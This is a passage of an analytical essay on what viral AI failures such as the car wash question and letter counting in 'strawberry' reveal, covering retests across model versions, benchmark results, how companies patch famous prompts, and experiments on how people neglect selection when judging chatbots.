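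The remedy is to rerun the whole set several times on both models. In one run of 100 questions, models with failure rates of 10% and 5% will produce about ten and five failures, a gap that chance could easily shrink or reverse. Over ten runs each, they will produce about 100 and 50, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. The set should also include questions that the old model got right. Marcus and Davis's set only partly meets this condition because they had thrown out the prompts that AI Dungeon answered well, so nobody can tell whether later models got worse on those.

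Testers who want to compare models later also need to run the old one many times, and keep every answer, before the company withdraws it. By the time of a May 2026 retest of the car wash question, the app had replaced Mistral 3 with a newer model, and Meta's Llama 4 was no longer accessible in the product the tester had used.

### The critic reruns his own pictures

Davis came close to this standard with image generators. In November 2024 he gave ChatGPT 17 prompts for unusual pictures, such as a rabbit with human ears and a bicycle without wheels. He had tried most of them on DALL-E 2 in 2022. He gave the model three chances at each prompt and explained what was wrong after each failed attempt. *Don't Ride This Bike!*, which he then wrote with Marcus, concluded that connecting language reliably to the visual world might take entirely new approaches.

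In July 2025 Davis (2025) ran all 17 again for *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*. ChatGPT had failed 11 in November and now failed four, all of them among the original 11. Davis called it "very substantially improved" and noted that the wrong pictures were mostly much closer to what he had asked for.

Davis's retest is better evidence of improvement than Alexander's because Davis reran the successes as well as the failures. As a critic, he also had little reason to flatter the model. But he ran each prompt only once, so regression to the mean may account for part of the gain.

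Of the four surviving failures, two involved bicycles. ChatGPT couldn't show both pedals in a usable position or draw a chain that formed a loop. Davis then wrote one new prompt, asking for a bicycle with both pedals visible, and ChatGPT failed that as well. This gives some support to Marcus's view that new failures are easy to find, at least ones similar to the old ones. Three years after Google promised "deep language understanding" with Imagen, Marcus wrote in *Image generation* that he didn't think the field had achieved it.

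Some failures last much longer. Keleher asked one image generator after another for a picture of a spider with one particular leg missing. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, he reports that the newest one came closest, because it removed a leg, but the wrong one. When he tried to correct it, he got a spider with five legs and part of another floating in space. But people who try a favourite prompt on every new model are more likely to write about it if it keeps failing.

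### The car wash from March to May

The car wash question let testers follow a failure through model updates as they happened. Christopher Horrocks of the University of Pennsylvania began the series in March 2026 with *The Carwash Test*, which put the question to consumer chatbots with the distance set at 100 feet. On March 22 he ran 20 combinations of model and setting, and eight gave the wrong answer. On May 3 he ran 51 more, and the subtitle of his *The Carwash Test, Part II* (2026) describes the question as a test "that most models still fail".

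Of the 51 runs, 21 (41%) gave the wrong answer. Horrocks sorted the other 30 into 11 passes, 10 answers that were right but padded, and 9 that were right but much too long. The subtitle is accurate only if long-winded right answers count as failures.

The May error rate was almost the same as March's 40%, but the batches differed too much for the totals to show whether models improved. The May batch included ten runs of systems from Alibaba, Moonshot and Proton that Horrocks hadn't tested before. Seven of the ten were wrong, and without these runs the rate was 34%. The batch also included six runs of Microsoft Copilot with a longer prompt that told it not to search and to rely on its own reasoning.

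The runs also weren't independent. With reasoning off, four OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, gave the same wrong answer word for word. Horrocks concluded that one shared response was reaching users under four model names. If so, those four failures are closer to one. With reasoning on, all of them except GPT-5.4 answered correctly, so the failure persisted in GPT-5.5 only when reasoning was off.

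Horrocks's most striking example of a failure that disappeared is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. On April 27 it reached the right answer in its visible reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and switched to "walk". On May 3 its reasoning again mentioned a resemblance to a riddle, but it kept the right answer. Horrocks says that DeepSeek updated the model between those dates, but he makes no claim about why the answer changed.

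The opposite happened with Mistral, a French company. In March, its Mistral 3 was right in two of its three modes. By May, its app had moved to Mistral Medium 3.5, which was right in none. Two modes recommended walking, and the third asked four questions without giving an answer. Horrocks called this a regression.

Both cases rest on one run per setting. On his methodology page for *The Carwash Test*, he explains that he opens a new chat, takes the first response as final and deletes the conversation, because most users get one answer. This is a reasonable way to sample what users see, but a poor way to detect a change in the model. If R1 was right half the time in both months, there was a 25% chance of seeing a failure and then a success. The April reasoning found the right answer and dropped it, as one would expect from a model that answers correctly only some of the time.

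For Mistral, suppose that the old and new models were equally good and that two of their six runs were correct. The chance that both correct runs came from the old model is one in five. Horrocks was also watching a dozen model families. If ten unchanged systems each had a 20% chance of giving a different verdict the second time, two on average would appear to change, and those two would get the most attention.

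Horrocks planned to extend the series in July 2026, so the published snapshots stop before GPT-6 and the other models from the second half of the year. Li and colleagues collected answers in July 2026, and GPT-5.4 still got fewer than half of the car-wash-like questions right. But Horrocks had already tested GPT-5.4 in March, so this result doesn't show whether newer models have the same failure.

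### Tests made to be hard for AI

If Marcus is right that general weaknesses remain while individual examples get fixed, a fixed test of such a weakness should stay hard from one generation of models to the next. The ARC-AGI tests, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, are a good way to check this because their designers look for tasks that ordinary people find easy and AI finds hard. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to explore, guess the aim and then reach it.

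*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 test in May 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Models improved faster on ARC-AGI-3. When it appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%, while people could solve every game (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*).

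The later scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. In the standard one, which is the same for every company, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write during a game. In the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between steps and can compress a long history to make room.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the company's models |
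|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | not given |

The figure for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's model, comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% is its best result in the standard setup, at the highest reasoning effort. At low effort it scored 17.5%. A critic could therefore accurately quote 17.5%, and an admirer 99.9%, for the same model on the same games.

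ARC Prize had tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for puzzle skill. GPT-6 Astra, in the adapted setup, needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. The organisation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

A low score at launch is partly a result of selection, because the designers of such a test look for what current models can't do. But a chance fix that might correct one famous prompt can't raise the score on a whole test from 3% to 95.8%. The ARC scores are strong evidence against the idea that a weakness that looks basic in one generation of models will last long. They cover only one kind of weakness, though. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and it doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is general intelligence. It is already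 considering what the next test should measure, which fits Alexander's cycle.

### How many failures survive

The retests of individual failures can be put side by side, with the caution that each row counts a different kind of prompt.

| Original failures | Retested | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9 by GPT-2, January 2020 | newer GPT-3, June 2022 | 2 to 4 |
| 6 by GPT-3, August 2020 | newer GPT-3, June 2022 | 1.5 by Alexander's marking; 2 wrong and 1 flawed by Davis and Marcus's |
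| The same 15 | GPT-4, 2023 | 0 |
| 5 image prompts, June 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | 3 |
| The same 5 | ChatGPT, June 2025 | 0 |
| 11 image prompts, November 2024 | ChatGPT, July 2025 | 4 |

In retests within about two and a half years, between a fifth and three fifths of the failures remained. By about three years, none did. These results cover 31 prompts, all chosen by critics or bettors. Even if the 20 prompts with no remaining failures were a fair sample, the true survival rate could be as high as 14%.

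Regression to the mean makes the early repairs look more complete than they were, especially for GPT-3. Retesting famous mistakes may do the same, because companies have the most reason to fix those. Failures that nobody publicised could last longer. Davis's index of his work, *Reports on Informal Experiments*, lists no rerun of the full GPT-3 set after June 2022. Those reruns could best show how many old mistakes have disappeared and how many new ones have appeared, but they stop before GPT-4.

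## When a famous failure disappears, has the weakness gone?

If companies repair famous failures first, a famous prompt that now works may be a poor sign of what else works. Letter counting is a good test of this because changing one word makes a new question. The instance is the exact famous prompt, "How many r's are in strawberry?" A variant is a close substitute, such as the same question about "cranberry". The class is the general kind of task that includes both, counting letters in words.

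### From strawberry to blueberry

In August 2025, a year after the strawberry screenshots, OpenAI released GPT-5. Users of the social network Bluesky asked it how many b's are in "blueberry", and it answered three instead of two. One user argued with it repeatedly without changing the answer, and the exchange went viral. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had been broken at the time and had made GPT-5 seem weaker than it was.

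A blogger then put both questions to ten models directly, bypassing ChatGPT and its router. Nine of the ten answered the strawberry question correctly all 100 times, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes answered two or four. Most of the models also answered the blueberry question correctly all 274 times, but GPT-5 Chat, a version of GPT-5, was often wrong. In one answer it spelled the word "blueberrby", adding a third b.

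A hundred correct answers in a row make a failure rate above about 3% on the strawberry prompt unlikely, but they didn't predict GPT-5 Chat's failures on "blueberry". Most of the other models had similar results on both words, so language models of that time clearly could count letters in at least some words that weren't famous.

The comparison put GPT-5 Chat at a disadvantage, though. People were talking about "blueberry" because GPT-5 had got it wrong, and nobody had searched for a word that Claude would get wrong. If someone had, Claude might have come last on that word.

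Three months later, Rabe, Clymo and Dong looked for such words. Their paper, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), shows screenshots from November 16, 2025. By then the most advanced models answered the strawberry question correctly, but small changes to it still produced mistakes from GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. For Gemini, an extra r in "strawberry" and a stray parenthesis were enough.

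Adding a parenthesis next to a word can change the tokens that the network receives, even though the number of r's stays the same. Rabe and colleagues list versions of "strawberry" that differ only in capitals, a leading space or a neighbouring punctuation mark, and GPT-4's vocabulary uses 22 different tokens to cover them. A model has to learn the spelling of each token separately.

They show six examples, which they describe as a selection from "a few attempts". Most people who post failures disclose less than that. Even if they made 30 attempts, a model that failed on only 1% of such questions would have had about one chance in two million of failing six times. The weakness was therefore common among the altered questions they tried, but several of these were odder than the original, with misspelled or invented words. The researchers also published screenshots from January 7, 2026, as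 evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself.

### The victory lap

On April 28, 2026, OpenAI announced fixes for the strawberry question and the car wash question. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* reported that ChatGPT got both right but repeatedly counted one r in "cranberry", a word users had raised in reply to OpenAI. TechRadar tried the car wash question with GPT-5.5 and was still advised to walk, so that fix didn't work for everyone.

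Both outlets suspected that OpenAI had hard-coded the answers, but their only evidence was the pattern of right and wrong answers, which other kinds of repair would also produce. TechRadar found a clearer sign of the car wash question's fame in Grok, a rival chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok gave the right advice and added that the question had become a popular test, so text about the test must have reached it through training or a web search.

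Google had a similar failure the following month, when its AI Overviews told people that there are two p's in "Google". TechCrunch's *Why Google's AI can't spell Google (or anything else)* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it was working to fix "this particular issue", which could mean letter counting in general or just that one query. PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'* reports that the answer soon vanished in one browser but not in another, and suggests that Google may have been switching off AI answers to certain queries. When PC Gamer asked how many r's there are in "enigmatic", the answer was one, followed by the correct spelling, which has none.

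### Six ways to repair a famous prompt

A famous failure can disappear without any action by the company. Many posts and articles state that "strawberry" has three r's, and later models train on them. A model that has learned this fact can answer the famous question without counting, but it will do no better on other words. It may also give the famous answer where it doesn't belong, as models did with the edited puzzles of Malek and colleagues. GPT-5 Chat may have done this when it said "blueberry" has three b's. But misplaced memory can't explain both that mistake and ChatGPT's answer that "cranberry" has one or two r's, because "cranberry" does have three.

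Developers can also add examples on purpose. Martínez and colleagues, in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on counting one letter and tested it on 7,790 words. The model got better at counting that letter and others, except "a". Models trained on other letters counted a's about as badly as the original. Extra training can therefore fix many errors beyond the examples it contains, but it can also leave gaps that are hard to predict.

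A third option is an instruction in the system prompt. According to *Claude's System Prompt* (2025), the prompt for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 told it to number each letter before answering any counting question. This covers all counting questions, but only in products that include the instruction. *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025) found that Anthropic had dropped the line for Claude 4, which passed the strawberry test without it. The post concludes that Anthropic had almost certainly trained the habit into the new model.

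Passing the most famous prompt once can't support that conclusion, since a model that had memorised the answer would also pass. The August 2025 test is better evidence. The blogger gave the models no instructions, and Claude Sonnet 4 still numbered the letters of "blueberry" one by one and correctly counted two b's. The habit persisted without the instruction, although it didn't prevent Claude 4.5's mistakes that November.

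Products can also pass the question to a reasoning mode or to a short computer program, which counts letters perfectly. This helps with every word, but only if the handover happens. Landymore reported that it didn't in the "seventeen" clip of September 2026. Reasoning isn't a complete fix either. *SubTokenTest* (2026), a benchmark of practical tasks that depend on the characters inside tokens, found that accuracy first rose and then fell as models wrote more reasoning.

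The fifth possibility is that the skill itself improves. Rabe and colleagues changed the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each token inside a model, so that it also carried information about the token's letters. They trained small models with and without this change on identical text. When asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the standard model output two and the modified model output three, the correct answer. On 2,450 other counting questions, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4%. Anyone who had tested only "strawberry" would have thought the problem was solved, but the modified model still got nearly three out of four of the other questions wrong.

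Finally, the product can simply stop answering, as Google's seems to have done. The table sets out what each repair predicts.

| Repair | Famous prompt | Close variants | Letter counting in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about the failure enter the training data | right | no better, sometimes the famous answer in the wrong place | no better |
| Extra training on many examples | right | mostly better | better, with gaps |
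| Instruction to count step by step | usually right | usually right | better, but only in that product |
| Handover to reasoning or code | right when it happens | right when it happens | much better when it happens |
| Improved skill | right more often | right more often | better |
| No answer shown | no visible mistake | still wrong if the filter misses them | no better |

Results on the famous prompt look much the same in every row, so only the other columns can distinguish a real improvement from a patch. OpenAI's results in April 2026 fit the first row best, but they would also fit a handover triggered by the strawberry question and not by the cranberry question.

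### Where the count gets lost

Tokens are the usual explanation for miscounted letters, but Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, objects that "strawberry" is a very common word, so its tokens should be familiar to any model however the software splits it.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of small open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models answered 10,000 counting questions, whose correct answers were evenly divided among one, two and three, and did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1", whatever the word.

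The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that detect information in a network's internal activity. At most layers, the probes identified how many times a letter occurred in a word with more than 80% accuracy, including for words they hadn't encountered in training. They could do this even when the model then gave the wrong answer. In the last layers, the correct count became less likely relative to wrong answers. In one Qwen model, the final layer alone raised the probability of the model's habitual answer, "1", by about 30%.

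If this is right, these models have much of the information but fail to use it, which again fits Firestone's distinction between competence and performance. It would also explain why spelling the word out helps, since the count then no longer depends on what remains after those last layers. Teaching a model to answer "three" for "strawberry" needn't change what happens to the count for any other word.

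Datta and colleagues tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and they note that much larger systems may behave differently. Their probes may also have guessed the count partly from the word's length, since a word that contains the same letter three times is usually long. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports that this flaw undermined the first version of a similar test, in which only 2 of 16 models beat a baseline built from clues in the word alone. Once the test controlled for length and other shortcuts, 14 of the 16 did so when the prompt included three examples. The models do seem to hold information about letter counts, but the 80% figure may overstate it.

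### The class in late 2026

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader test of eight open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, so it can't show how well the strongest commercial models spell. In its counting task, models give the total number of letters in a word, not the number of r's.

On that task the better models have nearly overcome the weakness. With four worked examples in the prompt, accuracy in the Qwen3.5 family rose with model size, from 70% to 88% to 96%. A newer Qwen model in reasoning mode got all 400 questions right. But accuracy fell sharply on words split into more tokens. Without examples or reasoning, the models were right about 98% of the time on English words that form a single token and 46% of the time on words split into six or more. With reasoning, accuracy was 100% and 75%.

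An admirer who tests a model on "getter" and a critic who tests it on "osphresiology" can honestly report different results. Google's Gemma 4 counted 14 letters in "osphresiology", which has 13. Letters were easier to count in random strings than in English words, because the software cuts random strings into smaller pieces.

Whether the weakness has gone also depends on how broadly we define it. The larger models could almost always tell whether a word contains a given letter. With four examples, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was right 89% of the time when asked for the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one word into another, and no other model did better than 43%. The best score was 6.75% when models had to copy the text between two numbered character positions in a document of a few hundred words. Reasoning mode cut one Qwen model's accuracy at recognising words that are palindromes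 from 95% to 89%.

The commercial models have their own gaps on easy questions. In December 2026 Google DeepMind introduced Humanity's First Exam, a test of how consistently models answer easy questions correctly. According to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, a rival's model got the top score, 92.4%. Even at that score, a product with hundreds of millions of users can supply plenty of new screenshots of wrong answers.

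### What a pass is worth

Suppose a strong model counts letters correctly 99% of the time and a weak one 50% of the time, which is roughly how Yank-Jacobs describes most models of 2024. Before the strawberry question became famous, a correct answer favoured the strong model by about 2 to 1, and a wrong answer favoured the weak one by 50 to 1.

Now suppose there is a 90% chance that the company has repaired this one prompt, whether the model is weak or strong. The weak model then passes 95% of the time and the strong one 99.9%. A pass favours "strong" by 1.05 to 1, which raises a 50% belief that the model is strong to 51%. Repeating the question doesn't help, because either model passes a repaired prompt every time. Even 100 passes in a row would favour "strong" by about 1.04 to 1.

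A failure keeps its full weight of 50 to 1, since it can happen only if the prompt is unrepaired. It is now also evidence of how hard the weakness is to repair. In 2024 hardly anyone had tried to repair it, so a miscount was equally likely whether the repair was easy or hard. Suppose an easily repaired weakness has a 5% chance of lasting through two years of public ridicule, and one that is hard to repair has a 50% chance. Then a model that still miscounts "strawberry" in 2026 is 10 to 1 evidence that the weakness is hard to repair.

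### Choosing another word

People who answered OpenAI's announcement with "cranberry" were right to change the word, because the dispute was always about the general skill and the old prompt no longer measured it. A company that has repaired a prompt may still feel that critics keep moving the target. Marcus's view that general weaknesses outlast the published examples can only be tested on unpublished ones.

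When people find a new word that a model miscounts, the strength of that evidence also depends on how many words they tried. If a strong model consistently miscounts one word in 100 and a weak one miscounts half of them, a failure on a single word chosen in advance favours "weak" by 50 to 1. A failure found by trying 20 words favours it by about 5.5 to 1, and one found by trying 500 is almost no evidence of weakness.

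Nobody knows how many words people tried in April 2026. They found "cranberry" within hours, and other berries were the obvious place to start, so they may have tried dozens of words rather than hundreds. The journalists who then asked the same question also got wrong answers, which ruled out a fluke or a forgery. But they couldn't tell whether "cranberry" was one of a few bad words, because they were testing a word the crowd had already selected.

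A tester could avoid this by drawing 200 words at random from a dictionary, asking about each in a new conversation and publishing the number of correct answers. The strong model would miss about two and the weak one about 100. The published words could end up in the next model's training data, so the next test would need a new list, which takes a few minutes to draw.

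## Do people allow for selection when they judge an AI?

Few people who see a chatbot miscount the letters in a word will test it on a random sample of other words. They judge the model from the screenshot, although its value as evidence depends on attempts they never see. Economists and psychologists have studied how people handle selected evidence, mostly using numbers, coloured balls and investment funds rather than chatbots. The usual mistake is selection neglect, which means treating a selected sample as if it were representative.

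### Averaging what is on the screen

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in Bonn in which a computer drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants earned more the closer their estimate was to the average of the six. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every number on the side they had guessed, but at most a few from the other side. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

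In one round, most participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers missing. Someone who had guessed "above 100" could work out that both missing numbers were below 100, which makes them 70 on average. The best estimate was therefore 110, whereas the visible numbers alone average 130. The median answer was 120. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each missing one, and its median answer was 110, so people could do the arithmetic once the computer had filled the gaps.

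Few people consistently made a partial correction for the missing numbers. About half of the participants used a stable method from round to round, and 87% of those either allowed for the missing numbers fully or ignored them completely. A group that learned the true average after each early round still made the same errors later.

Enke also tested whether people struggle to correct for selection or don't think of it. In one version the computer hid four of eight numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for, and participants could have counted each hidden number as 100. Many still averaged only the numbers they saw. An on-screen reminder of the hidden numbers cut the error by about half. The error also shrank when the visible numbers were easier to add up, even though the hidden ones were no easier to work out. This suggests that many people never thought of the hidden numbers.

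The computer chose numbers that agreed with each person's first guess, much as a social media feed shows more AI blunders to someone who has enjoyed a few. But unlike someone scrolling through a feed, Enke's participants knew the selection rule and how many numbers were missing, and they earned money for being right.

Experience with a subject doesn't remove the error either. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that investment companies advertise their better funds, whose median performance rank was between the 79th and 100th percentiles. These ranks needn't reflect skill, because a company that runs 20 funds with purely random results can expect the best of them to beat about 95% of all funds. In an experiment, both novice investors and financial professionals responded to the advertised results as if nobody had selected them. They did better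 only when the advertisement made the selection obvious. Koehler and Mercer attribute the error to a general habit of ignoring the set an example came from, rather than a failure to understand selection. Viewers need to make the same correction when a developer shows a video of its model's best attempt.

### When people know the rule

López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, found a case where the error disappears. Each of 186 students had a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds the computer drew five balls, replacing each before drawing the next. It showed the student every red ball it drew but only about one in ten of the blue ones. The student then guessed how many red balls the urn held and could win 10 euros for a correct guess.

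About 87% of the balls a student sees are red when the urn holds 40 red balls, and about 53% are red even when it holds only 10. Anyone who treats the visible balls as representative of the urn will therefore tend to guess 60, whichever urn it is.

| What the students knew | Share of guesses that were 60 |
|---|---|
| The exact rule for showing balls | 31.3% |
| That they would see only some of the draws | 53.1% |
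| Nothing about selection | 56.6% |

The true share of urns with 60 red balls was one in three, so the students who knew the rule were nearly right. The rule made the problem easy because the computer showed every red ball. They could divide the number of red balls by the number of draws. Viewers of a viral failure can't do this, because nobody tells them how many tries there were.

Warning students that they were seeing only some of the draws made little difference. The warned students were as confident as those who knew the rule. Confidence rose in all three groups over the rounds, even though the students' samples had so many red balls that random selection could hardly have produced them. A background in statistics didn't protect them.

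Enke's reminder worked much better than this warning, probably because Enke's participants already knew how to correct for the missing numbers and only needed to remember them. The students who received the warning had no way to correct for what was missing. If the same holds for viral failures, telling people that a screenshot is cherry-picked will help much less than telling them how many prompts it took to get it.

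Many of Enke's participants went wrong even though they knew the selection rule. López-Pérez and colleagues suspect that the problem must also be simple for people to allow for selection. Their students chose among three possible answers, whereas Enke's participants had to combine up to six numbers into an estimate.

### When weak evidence backfires

Some people think about what a speaker has left out. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, invented a game called the Stick Contest, modelled on a trial. Two contestants see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, that a judge can't see. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks' average length is more than five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is less. Each may show the judge one stick.

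The 723 participants first predicted which stick from an example set a contestant would show. Two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence, which was the longest stick for the contestant who wanted a long average and the shortest for the rival. Participants then acted as the judge and saw a single stick. Some saw one that only just supported the contestant's case, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "long".

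Participants gave their verdict on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. Those who had expected the strongest evidence gave the contestant's side an average of 35 after seeing the weak stick, so the evidence backfired. The others stayed at 50.

The reasoning behind the lower figure is sound. If the longest stick is six inches, the other four are no longer, so the average is very unlikely to exceed five. The chance is under 3% if all whole-inch lengths are equally likely. The skeptical participants adjusted in the right direction but, on average, not nearly enough, perhaps because some doubted that the contestant would show the longest stick.

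Most participants accepted this form of Bryan Caplan's argument about weak evidence from an able advocate. But the judge in the Stick Contest knew how many sticks there were, how long a stick could be, and what each contestant wanted, and people looking at a critic's screenshot rarely know as much. Participants had also just thought about the choice from the contestant's side, which may have prompted them to consider what the contestant was hiding. Barnett and colleagues don't suggest that people always reason this way unprompted. They also didn't assign people's expectations at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as effort.

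### What an easy mistake suggests about everything else

People who neglect selection overestimate how often a model makes the mistake in the screenshot. They may also infer too much from it about the model's other abilities. Judging a person's other abilities this way would be sensible, because an adult who can't count the r's in "strawberry" probably can't solve an equation either. We learn more about a person when they fail an easy task than when they fail a hard one.

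In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) use the term "human projection" for the habit of applying this reasoning to machines. They tested it with 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 in August 2023, got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. It failed about as often on problems that people found easy as on hard ones.

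The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results expected something different, with average estimates of around 90% for the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. They then estimated its chance of solving one hard problem, learned whether it had solved a different problem, and estimated its chance on the first one again.

Failures on easy problems lowered these estimates more than failures on hard ones. About 9% of people got a typical easy problem wrong, compared with 77% for a typical hard one. The estimated effect of difficulty implies that failing the easy one lowered the estimate by about five percentage points more. Solving a hard problem raised the estimate by about 13 points more than solving an easy one, so projection had a larger effect after successes than after failures in this experiment.

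The extra five points were a mistake in this case, because a problem's difficulty for people barely predicted ChatGPT's chance of solving it. Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that projection is irrational in general, since someone who knows little about how an AI works may have no better starting point than how a person would do. They also warn against generalizing from their results for an old model to the best systems, although they think the mismatch between human and machine difficulty persisted in the newer models of the time.

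Projection can also lead people to trust an AI too much. In another experiment, 117 people chose between a random human and an AI for each of 60 problems and saw whether their choice succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems. Humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and a humanlike presentation, 34% of people ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

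### Unhelpful answers to parents

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches a parent's question to a set of answers that people have checked, so its mistakes are usually good answers to a different question. The researchers looked for pairs of useless answers to the same question where one reflected a much more natural misunderstanding than the other. For example, when a parent asked which car seat to buy, one answer explained where in the car to install a seat and the other discussed brands of baby food.

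They showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real conversations each. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. For those last two, half the parents saw more reasonable mistakes and half saw stranger ones. Other parents had rated the two kinds equally unhelpful.

Parents' estimates of how often Dewey answers correctly fell 80% further after strange mistakes than after reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% further. The parents then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% picked the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Within three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second had used it. Those percentages represent only about 15 people and about six, so the result for actual use is much less certain than the result for the links.

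Dewey's users rate most of its answers as very useful, so parents who gave up on it because of a strange mistake probably lost a good tool. Viral failures are often strange answers to easy questions, though a strange mistake can also come from a hard question. For example, Google answered the easy question "How many rocks should I eat?" with a bizarre recommendation of one a day.

### An experiment in which easy mistakes barely mattered

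Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to find the same pattern but did not. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The simplest diagrams had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes with a fork or a similar complication. The tool made one, three or five errors, all on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

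Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and took part. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Seeing several errors instead of one didn't make errors on easy diagrams matter more.

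These seemingly contradictory results may be compatible, because the diagram experiment could easily have missed a small effect. In the mathematics experiment, an easy failure lowered participants' estimates of the AI's chance of success by about five percentage points more than a hard one did. The same drop in the diagram experiment would have made a 50-cent reward worth 2.5 cents less to participants, but Anthis and colleagues had designed their study to detect differences of about five cents.

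Bids were also an insensitive measure. Someone who took the tool's record at face value would have bid up to 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five. Actual bids fell by only six cents. Participants had to write the diagram descriptions themselves in the bidding phase, and may have doubted their ability to do so. Since bids changed so little when the error rate rose from 10% to 50%, they were unlikely to reveal a difference between easy and hard errors.

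Anthis and colleagues asked people how useful they expected AI to be, before and after the experiment. Errors on easy diagrams lowered these expectations more than errors on hard ones. So mistakes on easy tasks may change what people say about AI more than what they will pay for it. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because strange mistakes also changed which link the parents chose.

The experiments also differed in how much evidence people saw. In the mathematics experiment, people saw one result and had to guess the rest, while in the diagram experiment they saw ten results and then a summary of the error rate. Once people know the failure rate, a single embarrassing case may have less influence. They could also see where the errors fell. Someone who watched a tool fail on the five simplest diagrams and succeed on the five most complex could conclude that it was bad at simple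 diagrams and good at complex ones, and might then bid less for some tasks and more for others, which would leave the average unchanged. A viral screenshot shows neither a failure rate nor a pattern, so it is more like the single mathematics problem.

The tasks also differed in how embarrassing a failure was. Most adults have a firm idea of which school mathematics problems are easy, and an answer about baby food plainly doesn't help someone choose a car seat. A wrong diagram with three boxes is less embarrassing, and hardly anyone would send it to a friend as a joke.

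### How the two errors multiply

Someone who sees a viral failure can make two mistakes. They can assume the selected case is typical of how the model handles easy questions, and they can take its handling of easy questions as a sign of its general ability.

The chatbot in the earlier example is equally likely to be strong or weak on easy questions. A screenshot that took 1,000 tries to find should raise the belief that it is weak from 50% to 61%, but someone who ignores the number of tries will raise it to 98%. The viewer may want to know whether the chatbot is bad at drafting contracts. If 60% of chatbots that are weak on easy questions and 40% of strong ones are bad at contracts, then performance on easy questions is only a slight guide to skill at contracts. A viewer who reasons as if the chatbot were a person might put these figures at 95% and 5%.

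| How the viewer reasons | Belief that the chatbot is bad at contracts |
|---|---|
| Before seeing the screenshot | 50% |
| Allows for the tries and doesn't project | 52% |
| Ignores the tries but doesn't project | 60% |
| Allows for the tries but projects | 60% |
| Ignores the tries and projects | 93% |

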